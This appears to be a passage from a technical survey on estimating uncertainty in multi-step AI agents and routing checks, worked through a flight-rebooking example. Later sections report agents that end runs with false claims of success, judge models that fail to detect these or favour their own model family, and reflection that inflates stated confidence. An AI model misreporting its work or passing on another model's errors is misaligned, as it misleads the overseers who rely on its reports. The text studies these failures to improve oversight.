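An agent's product of stated confidences can be wrong because the confidences are wrong or because the steps depend on one another. Overconfidence makes the product too high, while positive dependence makes it too low. Take the two steps that each succeed 90% of the time and together succeed 85.5% of the time:

| Stated confidence at each step | Product | Product minus true success rate |
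|---|---|---|
| 0.950 | 0.903 | +0.048 |
| 0.925 | 0.856 | +0.001 |
| 0.900 | 0.810 | −0.045 |

In the middle row, the total looks calibrated for the run even though both step scores are too high. Correcting the step scores to 0.900 would make the total wrong. A builder who improves the step scores should check the total again against the outcomes of complete runs.

Lin and colleagues derive a test for inflated step scores from this. If errors cluster, dependence can only make the product of the step scores lower than the actual success rate, so a product far above that rate points to inflated scores.

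Few researchers have measured how strong the dependence is. Lin and colleagues tested chains of questions under four conditions and found a small positive correlation between errors only when the reasoning chains shared a context. The interval barely excluded zero, and they did not correct for running several tests. The dependence was clearer on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in which each action changes what the agent sees next. For both models tested, a step was more likely to be right if all the earlier ones had been. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the average success rates always underestimated the chance that every step was right.

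Their formula for this effect also explains why long runs are harder to estimate. Let $p_k$ be the overall success rate of step $k$, $R_{k-1}$ the share of runs without an error before it, and $\rho_k$ the correlation between success at step $k$ and an error-free run so far. In error-free runs, the success rate of step $k$ exceeds $p_k$ by

$$\rho_k\,\sigma_k\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is again the standard deviation of the step's outcome. With $p_k = 0.95$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the difference is 0.005 when 95% of runs are error-free so far, but 0.027 when only 40% are. Adding up these differences gives a limit on how wrong the product can be. In a typical run of 20 steps, that limit is above 1, and therefore useless, once the correlations reach about 0.13.

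Error-free runs also become scarce at later steps. If a builder has labelled 300 runs and each step has a 95% chance of succeeding when all earlier steps have succeeded, about 108 runs are still error-free after 20 steps. Lin and colleagues suggest that, with enough labels, fitting a confidence score to the outcome of the whole run may be better.

### Finding the steps that decide a run

Several research groups score the whole run without multiplying the confidence scores of its steps. Most of their methods produce an uncertainty score that can be used to rank runs but isn't a probability.

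Some of these methods try to identify the steps that matter most. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step $i$ an uncertainty $U_i$, based on its token probabilities, and a situational weight $W_i$. They combine the $N$ steps with a root mean square, which lets a few large values dominate:

$$U_{\text{run}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_i U_i)^2}.$$

The weight rises if the agent's work has drifted from the question, or if the result of an action doesn't match the action. For example, if the flight agent asks for fares and receives hotel prices, that step should get a high weight. The simplest version adds two text distances. A more elaborate version uses a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a series of measurements. Here, the state is whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track. The model needs labelled examples for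 training. On three sets of questions that agents could research online, SAUP improved AUROC by up to 20% over earlier methods.

Because the weight multiplies the uncertainty, a step that the model is certain about adds almost nothing, however far off track it is. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, address this by treating signs of trouble as risks in their own right. For each step, they calculate up to four signals and keep only the largest:

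- how improbable the words that carry content were, leaving out stop words, numbers and highly predictable words
- how closely the agent's message repeats one of its recent messages
- how poorly a tool's return matches the call
- how poorly the user's reply matches the agent's message

Keeping the largest risk is the same as keeping the lowest confidence, which is the minimum rule. TRACER then averages the riskiest steps and combines this average with the risk of the worst step. Suppose a run has eight steps with a risk of 0.2, one with 0.6 and one with 0.9. The mean risk is 0.31. If TRACER averages the riskiest fifth of the steps (0.6 and 0.9) and gives this average and the worst step equal weight, the score is (0.75 + 0.90) / 2 ≈ 0.83.

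Tayebati and colleagues tested the method on τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service tasks, with three models and three domains, and compared four ways of merging the signals. Keeping only the largest signal gave the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and domain, with a mean of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for adding the signals and 0.64 for multiplying them. This supports looking for the worst sign of trouble, but the signals aren't probabilities, so the result doesn't show that four calibrated scores should be combined by taking the minimum.

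TRACER also seemed to give early warnings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it flagged 68% of the failed airline runs and 97% of the failed retail and telecom runs within the first fifth of each run. However, these figures cover only failed runs. A rule that flagged every run at the first step would score 100%, so a builder also needs to know how many successful runs TRACER flagged.

### Following doubt from one step to the next

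Another group of methods tries to trace how an early doubt affects later decisions. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of decision $y_t$, given the request $x$, into two parts:

$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x) + I(y_t;\, y_{1:t-1} \mid x).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the earlier decisions are fixed. The last term is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones, which measures the uncertainty that the decision inherits. Suppose the flight agent would choose 9 October in six runs out of ten and 16 October in the other four, and always picks one flight for the first date and another for the second. Once the date is fixed, the choice of flight carries no uncertainty, so a method that looks only at that step would miss the 0.97 bits inherited from the choice of date.

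Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring every branch. With five options at each of 12 steps, there are about 244 million possible runs. UProp instead samples several decisions at each step, continues from one of them and repeats. Five samples at each of 12 steps require only 60 decisions per sampled run. It then estimates a later step's inherited uncertainty from how much the samples at earlier steps differed, with zero meaning they were all the same.

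By the chain rule, the entropy of a whole run is the sum of the remaining uncertainties alone. UProp also adds the inherited parts, so it counts an early doubt again at each later step that it affects. This may help find influential mistakes, but it makes long runs look more uncertain, so Duan and colleagues divide by a factor that grows with length. They report that UProp improves AUROC by 2.3% to 11% over methods designed for single answers. Like Oh and colleagues' formulation, their model can't account for seats that other customers buy during the run.

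UProp follows the order of the steps, but the steps that matter to a decision may not be the most recent ones. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, introduce RUPA, which represents a run as a graph. Each message, action, tool call or observation is a node, and links connect it to earlier nodes that it may depend on. The types of link include repetition, a response to an error, the latest outside information and simple succession. The uncertainty passed to the current step is a weighted average over the linked nodes:

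$$G_t = \frac{\sum_i w_{it}\,P_i}{\sum_i w_{it}}.$$

Here $P_i$ is the uncertainty stored at node $i$, and $w_{it}$ depends on the type of link and its age. The full formula also accounts for drift from the goal. Suppose the fee calculation follows a routine step with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a fare query that failed two steps before the calculation has an uncertainty of 0.8. The failed query is linked to the calculation by error feedback, which RUPA gives a strength of 0.85, and the routine step by simple succession, which has a strength of 0.35. RUPA also reduces a link's weight by a fifth for each extra step of distance. Leaving out a factor that RUPA estimates for each type of link, the weights are 0.68 for the failed query and 0.35 for the routine step, so the fee calculation receives an uncertainty of 0.56 from the two steps. An unweighted average would give 0.45. RUPA then adds a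 smaller contribution from the general trend of the run, as well as the current step's own uncertainty.

In a test with MiniMax-M2.7, replacing the links with random ones reduced the mean AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, so the pattern of links improves the AUROC slightly.

### Learning the combination from outcomes

If labelled runs are available, a builder can learn which features of a run predict success instead of choosing a formula in advance. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, by Zhang, Xiong and Wu, learns to turn 48 features into a confidence score. The features cover how token probabilities change between steps, how stable they are within a step, what happens in the first and last steps, and the shape of the run, including its number of steps. Unlike the other scores for complete runs, this one is meant to be a probability.

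| Question set | AUROC, last step only | AUROC, average over the run | AUROC, selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.699 | 0.692 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.614 | 0.649 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.604 | 0.551 | 0.644 |

Averaging over the whole run beat last-step scores on only one of the three sets, so including more steps is not enough by itself. The learned combination beat both on all three. Zhang, Xiong and Wu also tried neural networks that took the raw sequence of token probabilities as input. With 100 to 400 labelled runs, these had higher errors and less stable results than logistic regression on the features, so logistic regression is the better choice for a builder with a few hundred labels.

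### How much the methods add

Ma and colleagues compared four of the trajectory methods on the same runs, using six open models and three benchmarks. The table gives the mean AUROC over the benchmarks, first averaged over all six models and then for the models with the lowest and highest results.

| Method | All six models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the run | 0.636 | 0.492 | 0.806 |
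| UProp | 0.663 | 0.567 | 0.836 |
| SAUP | 0.666 | 0.520 | 0.842 |
| TRACER | 0.670 | 0.525 | 0.823 |
| RUPA | 0.706 | 0.577 | 0.861 |

RUPA came first for every model on average, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. But the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of method. All five scores varied by about 0.3 between models, while the gap between the best and worst method was 0.07.

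The older methods also did worse here than in the papers that introduced them. In Tayebati and colleagues' test on τ²-bench, TRACER's mean AUROC was 0.73 and SAUP's was 0.56, no better than plain entropy. In Ma and colleagues' comparison on the same benchmark, both averaged 0.66. The two tests used different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a published advantage may not carry over to another agent. The same caution applies to RUPA's lead, which also comes from the paper that introduced it.

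Stronger evidence for RUPA comes from a test in which the agent sampled several actions at each step and took the one with the lowest uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.5-27B completed 10.5% of the command-line tasks when it picked actions at random, 15.0% when it used SAUP's scores and 21.3% when it used RUPA's. RUPA gave the highest success rate for all four models in this test, on both Terminal-Bench and GAIA. The sampled actions at a step share the same history, so RUPA must have distinguished better actions from worse ones and not just long runs from short ones.

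### Run length as a rival explanation

The AUROC of a finished run's score doesn't have that protection, because failed runs are often longer. In Matsnev's tests, random numbers predicted success on ALFWorld as well as real confidences did. Matsnev also gave each run a score of 1 divided by its number of steps. The table compares this score with four ways of combining the confidences GPT-5.1 stated when the prompt asked for one per step.

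| Score for the run | AUROC, WebShop | AUROC, ALFWorld | AUROC, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step's confidence | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.424 |
| Mean | 0.783 | 0.645 | 0.526 |
| Minimum | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.564 |
| Product | 0.781 | 0.909 | 0.503 |
| 1 / number of steps | 0.735 | 0.957 | 0.529 |

On ALFWorld, the product of real confidences scored a high 0.909, but length alone scored 0.957, so the result is not evidence that the confidences were informative. On WebShop, the last step's confidence did clearly better than length, so it probably contained real information about success. On REAL, no score was far from chance. A different one of the four rules came first on each benchmark, and each column is based on only about 100 runs. Choosing the best rule after seeing the results could therefore make almost any confidence score look good.

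Matsnev's formula takes a root of the product, which makes it a geometric mean and would remove most of the effect of length. But the reported figures fit a plain product. When Matsnev replaced the ALFWorld confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1, the ECE was 0.565, almost equal to the 57.5% success rate, so the combined scores must have been close to 0. The geometric mean of many such numbers would be close to 0.4.

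Scores based on the worst step can also reflect the length of the run. If each step has an independent 5% chance of an unusually high risk signal, a run of 10 steps has a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a run of 40 steps has an 87% chance. TRACER and RUPA both use repetition, which is also common in long runs where the agent is stuck. Neither Tayebati and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues used run length as a baseline. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests on τ²-bench, the number of turns alone had a mean AUROC of about 0.66. TRACER and SAUP had the same AUROC in Ma and colleagues' comparison on that benchmark, although the two studies used different models.

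Length is a legitimate signal, and Holistic Trajectory Calibration explicitly includes it as a feature. But it can't show whether the agent has the wrong Friday or an incomplete fare list, and a run may be long only because the customer asked many questions. While the agent is still working, only the number of steps so far is available.

A builder can test whether a trajectory score adds information beyond the number of steps by fitting one logistic regression on the number of steps and another on the number of steps plus the score, then comparing the two on new runs. A simpler check is whether the score separates successful from failed runs of similar length.

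## Choosing a check for each kind of doubt

A low score for a whole run suggests that something is wrong, but the router also has to choose a check. Separate scores help it choose because the evidence that would settle each doubt is in a different place.

| Low score | Check | In the flight example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A question to the user | "Do you mean the 9th or the 16th?" | Only the customer knows what they meant |
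| Tool | A second source, or a repeated query if the fault may be temporary | Compare the fare list with the airline's schedule | The agent's model has no independent evidence about what the tool returned |
| Environment | A fresh reading just before the action | Read the seat data again | The old reading was accurate, so only its age is in doubt |
| Output | A test if one exists, otherwise a second model or a human expert | Recalculate the fee in code | The agent already has the information, so someone else can redo the work |

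Lin and colleagues recommend similar pairings of doubts and responses, but still count choosing the right response for each source of doubt among the field's open problems. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) proposes a system that automates part of this choice. The system compares the agent's next action under several readings of the request and separates the doubt caused by an ambiguous goal from the doubt that would remain after clarification. The agent then asks the user, looks for evidence or acts. This covers the first row of the table, but doesn't distinguish stale seat data from a truncated fare list.

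### What a crossed check wastes

A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. Lin and colleagues describe this as intervention advantage. If $U$ is the value of the final result and $h$ the run so far, the advantage of check $i$ is

$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{check } i,\ h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue},\ h].$$

A check is worth making if its expected benefit outweighs the time and resources it takes. That benefit can differ greatly between two runs with the same risk of failure, because a single question may be enough to fix one run when the other can no longer be fixed.

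Suppose the flight agent has a second model check the fee for 9 October, and this raises output confidence from 0.92 to 0.99. If the four doubts are independent, the probability that the whole change is right rises only from 0.33 to 0.35, because the agent may still have the wrong Friday, in which case the customer doesn't need that fee. Asking the customer which Friday they meant would instead raise the probability to about 0.60.

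Other checks that don't match the kind of doubt fail in similar ways. The customer can't tell the agent whether the fare tool dropped a flight. A human expert who reviews the same 40-minute-old seat data will reach the same conclusion as the agent. A mismatched check can also do harm if the booking is then logged as "verified", because a colleague may assume the date was checked.

### Settling the task first

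The agent should resolve doubt about the task first, because the other three scores depend on its reading of the request. The fare list, the seat data and the fee are all for 9 October. If the customer meant the 16th, the agent has to discard all three scores and the work behind them. At a task confidence of 0.55, any check on those items has a 45% chance of being wasted.

The agent resolves tool doubt next, because the fee calculation uses the fare data. A second model that recalculates the fee from a faulty fare table will reproduce the error. The agent rereads the seats last, just before making the change, because the reading starts to go out of date immediately. If it then waits 20 minutes for the customer, environment confidence falls to 0.85.

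As an exception, the agent can search fares for both Fridays while it waits for a reply, since a search takes seconds and changes nothing. But it shouldn't ask a human expert to price both.

Checks also have to come early enough to help. In Lin and colleagues' household tasks, the first wrong action came about a third of the way through a run for one model and a fifth for the other. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but fewer than one in ten of the runs succeeded, because the agent had used too many of its 50 steps.

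### Comparing the checks

| Check | Catches | Misses | False alarms | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the user | Misread requests | Faults the user can't see | Questions about requests that were already clear | Little compute, but minutes or hours of waiting |
| Repeated query | Temporary faults | Faults that recur on every call | Few, unless the data changed between calls | One call, usually seconds |
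| Second source | Faults that the sources don't share | Errors that both sources copied | Each time the second source is wrong | One call, plus access to the source |
| Fresh reading | Changes since the last reading | Data that were wrong from the start | Very few | One call, usually seconds |
| Test in code | Errors that the test covers | Errors in the test's own rules | Correct results that an outdated rule rejects | Very little to run, more to write |
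| Second model | Slips that are visible in the work | Errors that both models make | Often many | One or more model calls |
| Human expert | Unusual cases and matters of judgement | Errors hidden by missing records | Depends on the expert and the instructions | Highest cost, minutes to days |

Only the error rates for models have been measured much in published work. A builder will have to estimate the others from logs, and should pay as much attention to false alarms as to missed errors. For example, suppose the fare tool is right 95% of the time and the second source 90%, with independent errors and two possible answers. They will disagree in 14% of cases, and the tool will usually be right in those cases. The agent should therefore investigate a disagreement further instead of simply adopting the second answer.

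Under a rule that Lin and colleagues give from research on learning to defer, the agent should hand a case to a human expert when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. A case that is just as hard for the expert isn't worth handing over, however unsure the agent is. Reviewers who receive too many cases also become less careful, which raises the expert's expected loss.

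The practitioner's guide lists four things for a builder to consider: what access they have to the model, how much they can spend per step, what the score will trigger, and whether they have labelled runs. What the score will trigger matters most for choosing checks. Poor calibration does little damage when a score only adds a note to a log, but much more when the score decides whether an irreversible action goes ahead. Because such scores are often unreliable, the guide's examples include systems that adjust an agent's permissions to the estimated risk of an action.

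### Asking the same model to look again

For doubt about the output, the easiest check to build is a prompt that asks the agent's own model to review its work. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) calls this intrinsic self-correction when the same model writes, criticises and revises an answer without tools, correct labels or human feedback. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models can't reliably fix their own errors this way and sometimes make their answers worse. When revision does help, the feedback typically comes from outside the model, for example from a tool.

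Better models may not solve the problem, because their errors may be harder to catch. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude, corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that stronger models make deeper errors. That comparison covers only a few old models, but a larger study found a similar pattern. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them. The checkers rejected weak models' errors more easily, partly because weak models contradicted themselves more often.

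### Reflection when confidence is low

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (AUQ), by Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), describes the best-developed system for turning a confidence score into a self-check. At every step, the model writes an action, a confidence from 0 to 1 and an explanation of its doubts.

First, it keeps the confidence and explanation in the agent's memory next to each action and observation. No rule blocks an action at this stage, but having "I am not sure the list is complete" in its own history is meant to lead the model to look for more information before it commits itself.

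Second, if confidence falls below a threshold, AUQ holds the action back and asks the model to address the concerns in its explanation. It samples three revised actions in parallel, with up to three rounds of revision each, and gives every distinct action $a$ the score

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k\,\mathbb{1}[a_k = a],$$

where $c_k$ is the confidence stated with sample $k$, $N$ is the number of samples, and the indicator is 1 when the sampled action matches $a$. Suppose one sample would change the booking, with confidence 0.90, and two would reread the seat data, with confidences 0.80 and 0.70. The scores are 0.30 and 0.50, so the agent rereads the data even though the single most confident sample would have changed the booking. If the best score is still too low and the agent has been working from only its last few steps, AUQ loads the full history and reflects once more.

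Zhang and colleagues tested AUQ on 140 household tasks from ALFWorld and 140 shopping tasks from WebShop. The table compares AUQ with ReAct, the standard loop of reasoning and acting, and with other ways of using extra computation. To calculate ECE, they used the lowest confidence in each run as that run's score.

| Method | ALFWorld: success | WebShop: success | ALFWorld: ECE | WebShop: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
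| ReAct | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.255 | 0.329 |
| Reflexion (a third attempt after two failures) | 67.9% | 30.7% | 0.199 | 0.272 |
| Reflection at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% | 0.185 | 0.298 |
| Majority vote over six samples per step | 69.5% | 37.1% | 0.178 | 0.242 |
| AUQ, memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.104 | 0.138 |
| AUQ, reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.131 | 0.262 |
| AUQ, both | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.093 | 0.210 |

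Keeping confidence in memory mainly improved calibration. On its own, it added only about three successes per benchmark, which fits the evidence that models often don't act on doubts in their context. Reflection produced most of the additional successes.

In the paired results on ALFWorld, AUQ's reflection helped more often than it hurt. AUQ and ReAct both succeeded on 84 tasks and both failed on 31. AUQ succeeded on 20 of the 51 tasks that ReAct failed, and failed on 5 of the 89 that ReAct completed. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one of those 5 tasks, the agent had correctly found a pen, but during reflection it flagged the pen as possibly a pencil, went to search a drawer and ran out of steps.

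Sampling explains part of AUQ's gain over ReAct, so the result is weaker evidence against the pessimism about self-correction than it appears. A majority vote that used no reflection or confidence achieved more than half of that gain on both benchmarks. AUQ's lead over the vote is about seven tasks on ALFWorld and eight on WebShop, which could be noise. AUQ also did better than a baseline that reflected at every step, but that baseline didn't sample several candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reflecting only when confidence is low.

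AUQ also selects among candidates for a single step, so it needs a score that separates right candidates from wrong ones within that step. A confidence score that is well calibrated across many questions may still fail to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, as shown by Taubenfeld and colleagues, cited in the survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues.

DeepResearch Bench consists of 100 research tasks that each end in a written report. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same research system scored 51.97 out of 100 with AUQ and 50.62 without it. Using GPT-5.1, it scored 52.09 with AUQ. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the reports, so its bias toward familiar text may have affected the comparison with systems built on other models.

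The more serious problem for a router is that reflection raised stated confidence in 92% to almost 100% of the steps where it ran, often by more in runs that went on to fail. Zhang and colleagues call this delusional confirmation, in which the model generates a plausible justification and then relies on it. The router shouldn't treat a higher score after reflection as a passed check, because it isn't evidence that the agent has resolved the doubt.

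Reflection also takes substantial computation. It ran on 35% to 86% of steps, depending on the threshold and the length of the memory. Zhang and colleagues argue that it can offset this computation by preventing long failed runs. On the tasks that both agents completed, AUQ took an average of 13.7 steps and ReAct took 16.2. They also warn that the added delay may be unacceptable in live conversation, and that stated uncertainty is less reliable in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

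For the flight agent, reflection works better for doubt about the fee than for doubt about the date, because the samples, like reruns, can all pick the same Friday. Reflection helps with the other doubts only if it leads the agent to fetch new information, and the router can trigger that fetch directly.

### Using a model as a judge

A second model can judge a single action or a whole run. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared such judges with expert labels on web agents' runs. At a cut-off of 0.5, language models that write out their judgements were right 77–89% of the time when they declared a run successful. But they recognised only 35–65% of the successful runs, so they would have sent back at least a third of the good work. They were much better at ranking successful runs above failed ones, with an AUROC of about 0.92 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.93 for Anthropic's Opus, so many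 of these false alarms come from the choice of cut-off.

Runs that end with a false claim of success are harder to detect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judge models could tell these runs from real successes. Across five judge models and several prompts, no setup had an AUROC above 0.65. Giving the judge the full task specification didn't help (for Claude Sonnet, the AUROC was 0.632 with it and 0.640 without). The judges treated long, complex sequences of calls as a sign that the task was complete, whether or not any call had changed the record. This test is closer to a router's problem than the web-agent test is, because a run that has openly failed doesn't need a judge.

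A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it checks. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the request and the reply had no way to detect them. A 14-billion-parameter model used this way flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the fault-free versions just as often, so these were false alarm rates. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every one of these faults and flagged none of 100 fault-free runs. Real faults are probably less tidy than one inserted error in a scripted process, but the comparison shows why a builder should always run a judge on good work too.

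A judge that can check the outside world can still be swayed by what it is told. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which a judge with tools confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly. When it was given a false note from an earlier "expert" screening, it still confirmed the 200 rows but failed the run, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.70. A router should therefore send the judge the work without the agent's confidence score or the reason for the check.

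*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues for grading the records in external systems and ignoring the agent's account of what it did. For a completed booking change, that means looking up the booking, which requires less computation and less interpretation than using a judge.

### Errors that the agent and its checker share

A checker that runs on the same model as the agent may score the agent's work too generously, because judges tend to favour output from their own model family. This is called self-preference. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found it in all four of its judges when they scored complaint handling. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, and much smaller for GPT-5. In *GAUGE* (2026), same-family preference between Claude and GPT judges amounted to 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, but the judges still largely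 agreed on which agents were better. Self-preference is therefore a bigger problem when work is checked against a fixed pass mark than when agents are ranked.

The other problem is shared error, where the checker accepts a mistake because it would have made the same one. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove shared error, since a lenient checker accepts other models' mistakes too. Builders can copy the test in *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions. The test uses only wrong answers, hides which model wrote them, and compares how often a checker accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts those of other models.

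Shared errors limit how much repeated checking helps. Suppose an agent has made 100 mistakes with fees. The checker always accepts 10 of them, because it misreads the same fare rule as the agent, and accepts each of the other 90 with probability 0.2. On average, one check lets 28 mistakes through, two let through about 14, and three about 11. More checks can't reduce the number below 10. If each check instead accepted every mistake independently with probability 0.28, three checks would let through only about 2.

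*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes a practical test of whether repeated checks make independent errors. The builder collects the agent's own mistakes, runs the checker twice on each and counts how many mistakes both runs accept. In the paper's example, both runs accept 14, compared with the 8 expected if their errors were independent. Repeating the check is a cheap way to gain reliability if the correlation is small, but if it is large, the builder should spend the money on a different model family, a tool or another source of evidence.

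Using a different model family gives only partial independence, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes about panels of mixed judges. Automatic checkers can also make correlated errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight answers to the same prompt, so the eight results gave only as much information about its errors as 1.7 independent results. The correlation was near zero where the checker only tidied the format, but reached 0.69 where it interpreted the structure of an answer. A fee calculator that handles an unusual fare rule incorrectly will likewise repeat the error on every sample.

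### The flight example from start to finish

At 10:40, the agent is ready to change the booking, and two scores are below the threshold of 0.75. The router sends a question to the customer first.

| Time and event | Task | Tool | Environment | Output | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:40, plan ready | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.92 | Ask which Friday |
| 10:55, customer replies "the 9th" | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.92 | Reread the seat data |
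| 10:55, a seat is still free | 0.99 | 0.90 | Above 0.99 | 0.92 | Change the booking |

Environment confidence fell while the agent waited, so a reading at 10:40 would have been partly wasted. The product of the four final scores is 0.82, and whether the remaining 18% is acceptable depends on the threshold. The change should still be conditional on the booking version, a free seat and a maximum fee.

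If the customer replies "the 16th", the router discards the tool, environment and output scores, and the agent starts again with fares for that day. If the customer doesn't reply, the agent leaves the booking alone, because it can't treat silence as confirmation or get the answer from a second model or a fresh reading.

If the seat check shows that the 07:10 flight is full, the agent returns to the fare list, chooses another flight and calculates a new fee. This can renew the doubt about the task, because a customer who asked for "the morning" may not want the only remaining flight, at 11:50. The router then has to ask the customer another question, about the departure time.

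Now suppose the customer has confirmed the date, but tool confidence is 0.68 because a second source contradicts the fare tool, and output confidence is 0.71. The agent finds out why the sources disagree, for example by comparing the fare class in each with the one on the ticket. It then recalculates the fee in code from the corrected data. If the code returns €60 and the agent's earlier figure was €45, sampling the same model again and taking a vote would add little. The agent should compare the rules behind the two figures and, if it can't tell which applies, pass both calculations and the ticket to a human expert. The customer keeps the original flight until the expert replies.

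## Setting the thresholds

The router in the flight example compares every score with 0.75, but nothing about flights makes 0.75 the right number. The best threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how many resources the check uses and how many mistakes it catches. A builder who can estimate all three can calculate the threshold.

### From Chow's reject option to a rule for checks

In 1970, Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, which statisticians call the reject option. A wrong label carries a penalty of 1, a right one carries none, and declining carries a penalty of $\lambda$. As Lin and colleagues restate the result, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of its most likely label is below $1-\lambda$. If the penalty for declining is 0.1, it should answer only when that probability is at least 90%. The threshold depends only on the penalties,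 and the model supplies the probability to compare with it.

A check on an agent's work is less clean than declining, because it can miss errors and raise false alarms. Let $q$ be the probability that the work is wrong, which is one minus the confidence, and $L$ the loss if a wrong result goes through. A check costs $c$ and catches a share $d$ of the errors. It also objects to a share $f$ of the right results, and each of these false alarms costs $k$ to sort out. The expected loss is $qL$ without the check and

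$$c + q(1-d)L + (1-q)fk$$

with it. The check is worth making when it lowers the expected loss, which happens when

$$q > \frac{c + fk}{dL + fk}.$$

If the check never errs ($d = 1$ and $f = 0$) and the loss is 1, this becomes $q > c$, which is Chow's rule.

Suppose a wrong booking change costs the travel company 200 dollars. A check costs 4 dollars, catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of good changes. Each false alarm costs 20 dollars. The formula gives (4 + 1) / (160 + 1) = 0.031, so the router should verify any change with confidence below about 97%. If a wrong change costs 20 dollars instead, the formula gives 5/17 = 0.294, and the threshold falls to about 71%.

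| Change to the 200-dollar example | Verify when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.969 |
| A mistake costs 400 dollars | 0.984 |
| A mistake costs 20 dollars | 0.706 |
| The check catches only 40% of errors | 0.938 |
| The check objects to half of the good changes | 0.918 |
| The check costs 20 dollars | 0.870 |

A check that misses more errors lowers the confidence threshold, because it is worth running only when an error is more likely. If the check costs more than the average loss it would prevent when the output is wrong ($c > dL$), it isn't worth running at any confidence level. For example, a 20-dollar review that catches 80% of errors saves at most 16 dollars on average when a mistake would cost 20 dollars.

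### What a miscalibrated score costs

The formula is accurate only if $q$ is the true probability that a change is wrong. In the 200-dollar example, a check is worth $161q - 5$ dollars on average. Suppose the agent states 98% confidence in changes that are right only 90% of the time. The router sets $q$ to 0.02, calculates that a check would lose 1.78 dollars, and skips it. The true $q$ is 0.10, so the check would have been worth 11.10 dollars. Over 1,000 such changes, the company loses about 11,100 dollars by skipping the checks.

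The opposite error, underconfidence, costs less here. If the agent states 90% for changes that are right 98% of the time, the router wastes an average of 1.78 dollars on each change by checking it. A needless check wastes at most 5 dollars, far less than the 156 dollars that skipping a check can lose.

Miscalibration doesn't change the decision to verify when the stated and true confidence are on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold is above 80%, a change with a stated confidence of 80% and a true one of 60% should be verified at either value. Extra labels are therefore most useful for scores near the threshold, as long as the builder still samples some of the highest scores.

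### A threshold for each check

The four doubts lead to different losses and different checks, so each needs its own threshold. The costs in this table are invented, like the scores in the flight example.

| What may be wrong | Check | Loss (dollars) | Cost of the check (dollars) | Errors caught | False alarms, average cost per good result (dollars) | Verify below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: the Friday | Question to the customer | 200 | 10 | 95% | 0 | 0.95 |
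| Tool: a missing flight | Second source | 30 | 1 | 80% | 1 | 0.92 |
| Environment: the seat is gone | Fresh reading | 200 | 0.10 | 99% | 0 | 0.9995 |
| Output: the fee | Second model | 20 | 1 | 70% | 1 | 0.87 |
| Output: the fee | Human expert | 20 | 12 | 90% | 0 | 0.33 |

The 10 dollars for a question represent the customer's annoyance and the delay. With these thresholds, the router would still ask about the Friday and reread the seat data. It would also check the fare list against a second source, because the tool confidence of 0.90 is below 0.92. A threshold of 0.75 suits only a check that costs about a quarter of the loss it prevents, and none of these five checks has a ratio near that.

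Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, builds a system of this kind for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot can carry it out, ask or refuse. The operator states how bad each combination would be:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
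| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

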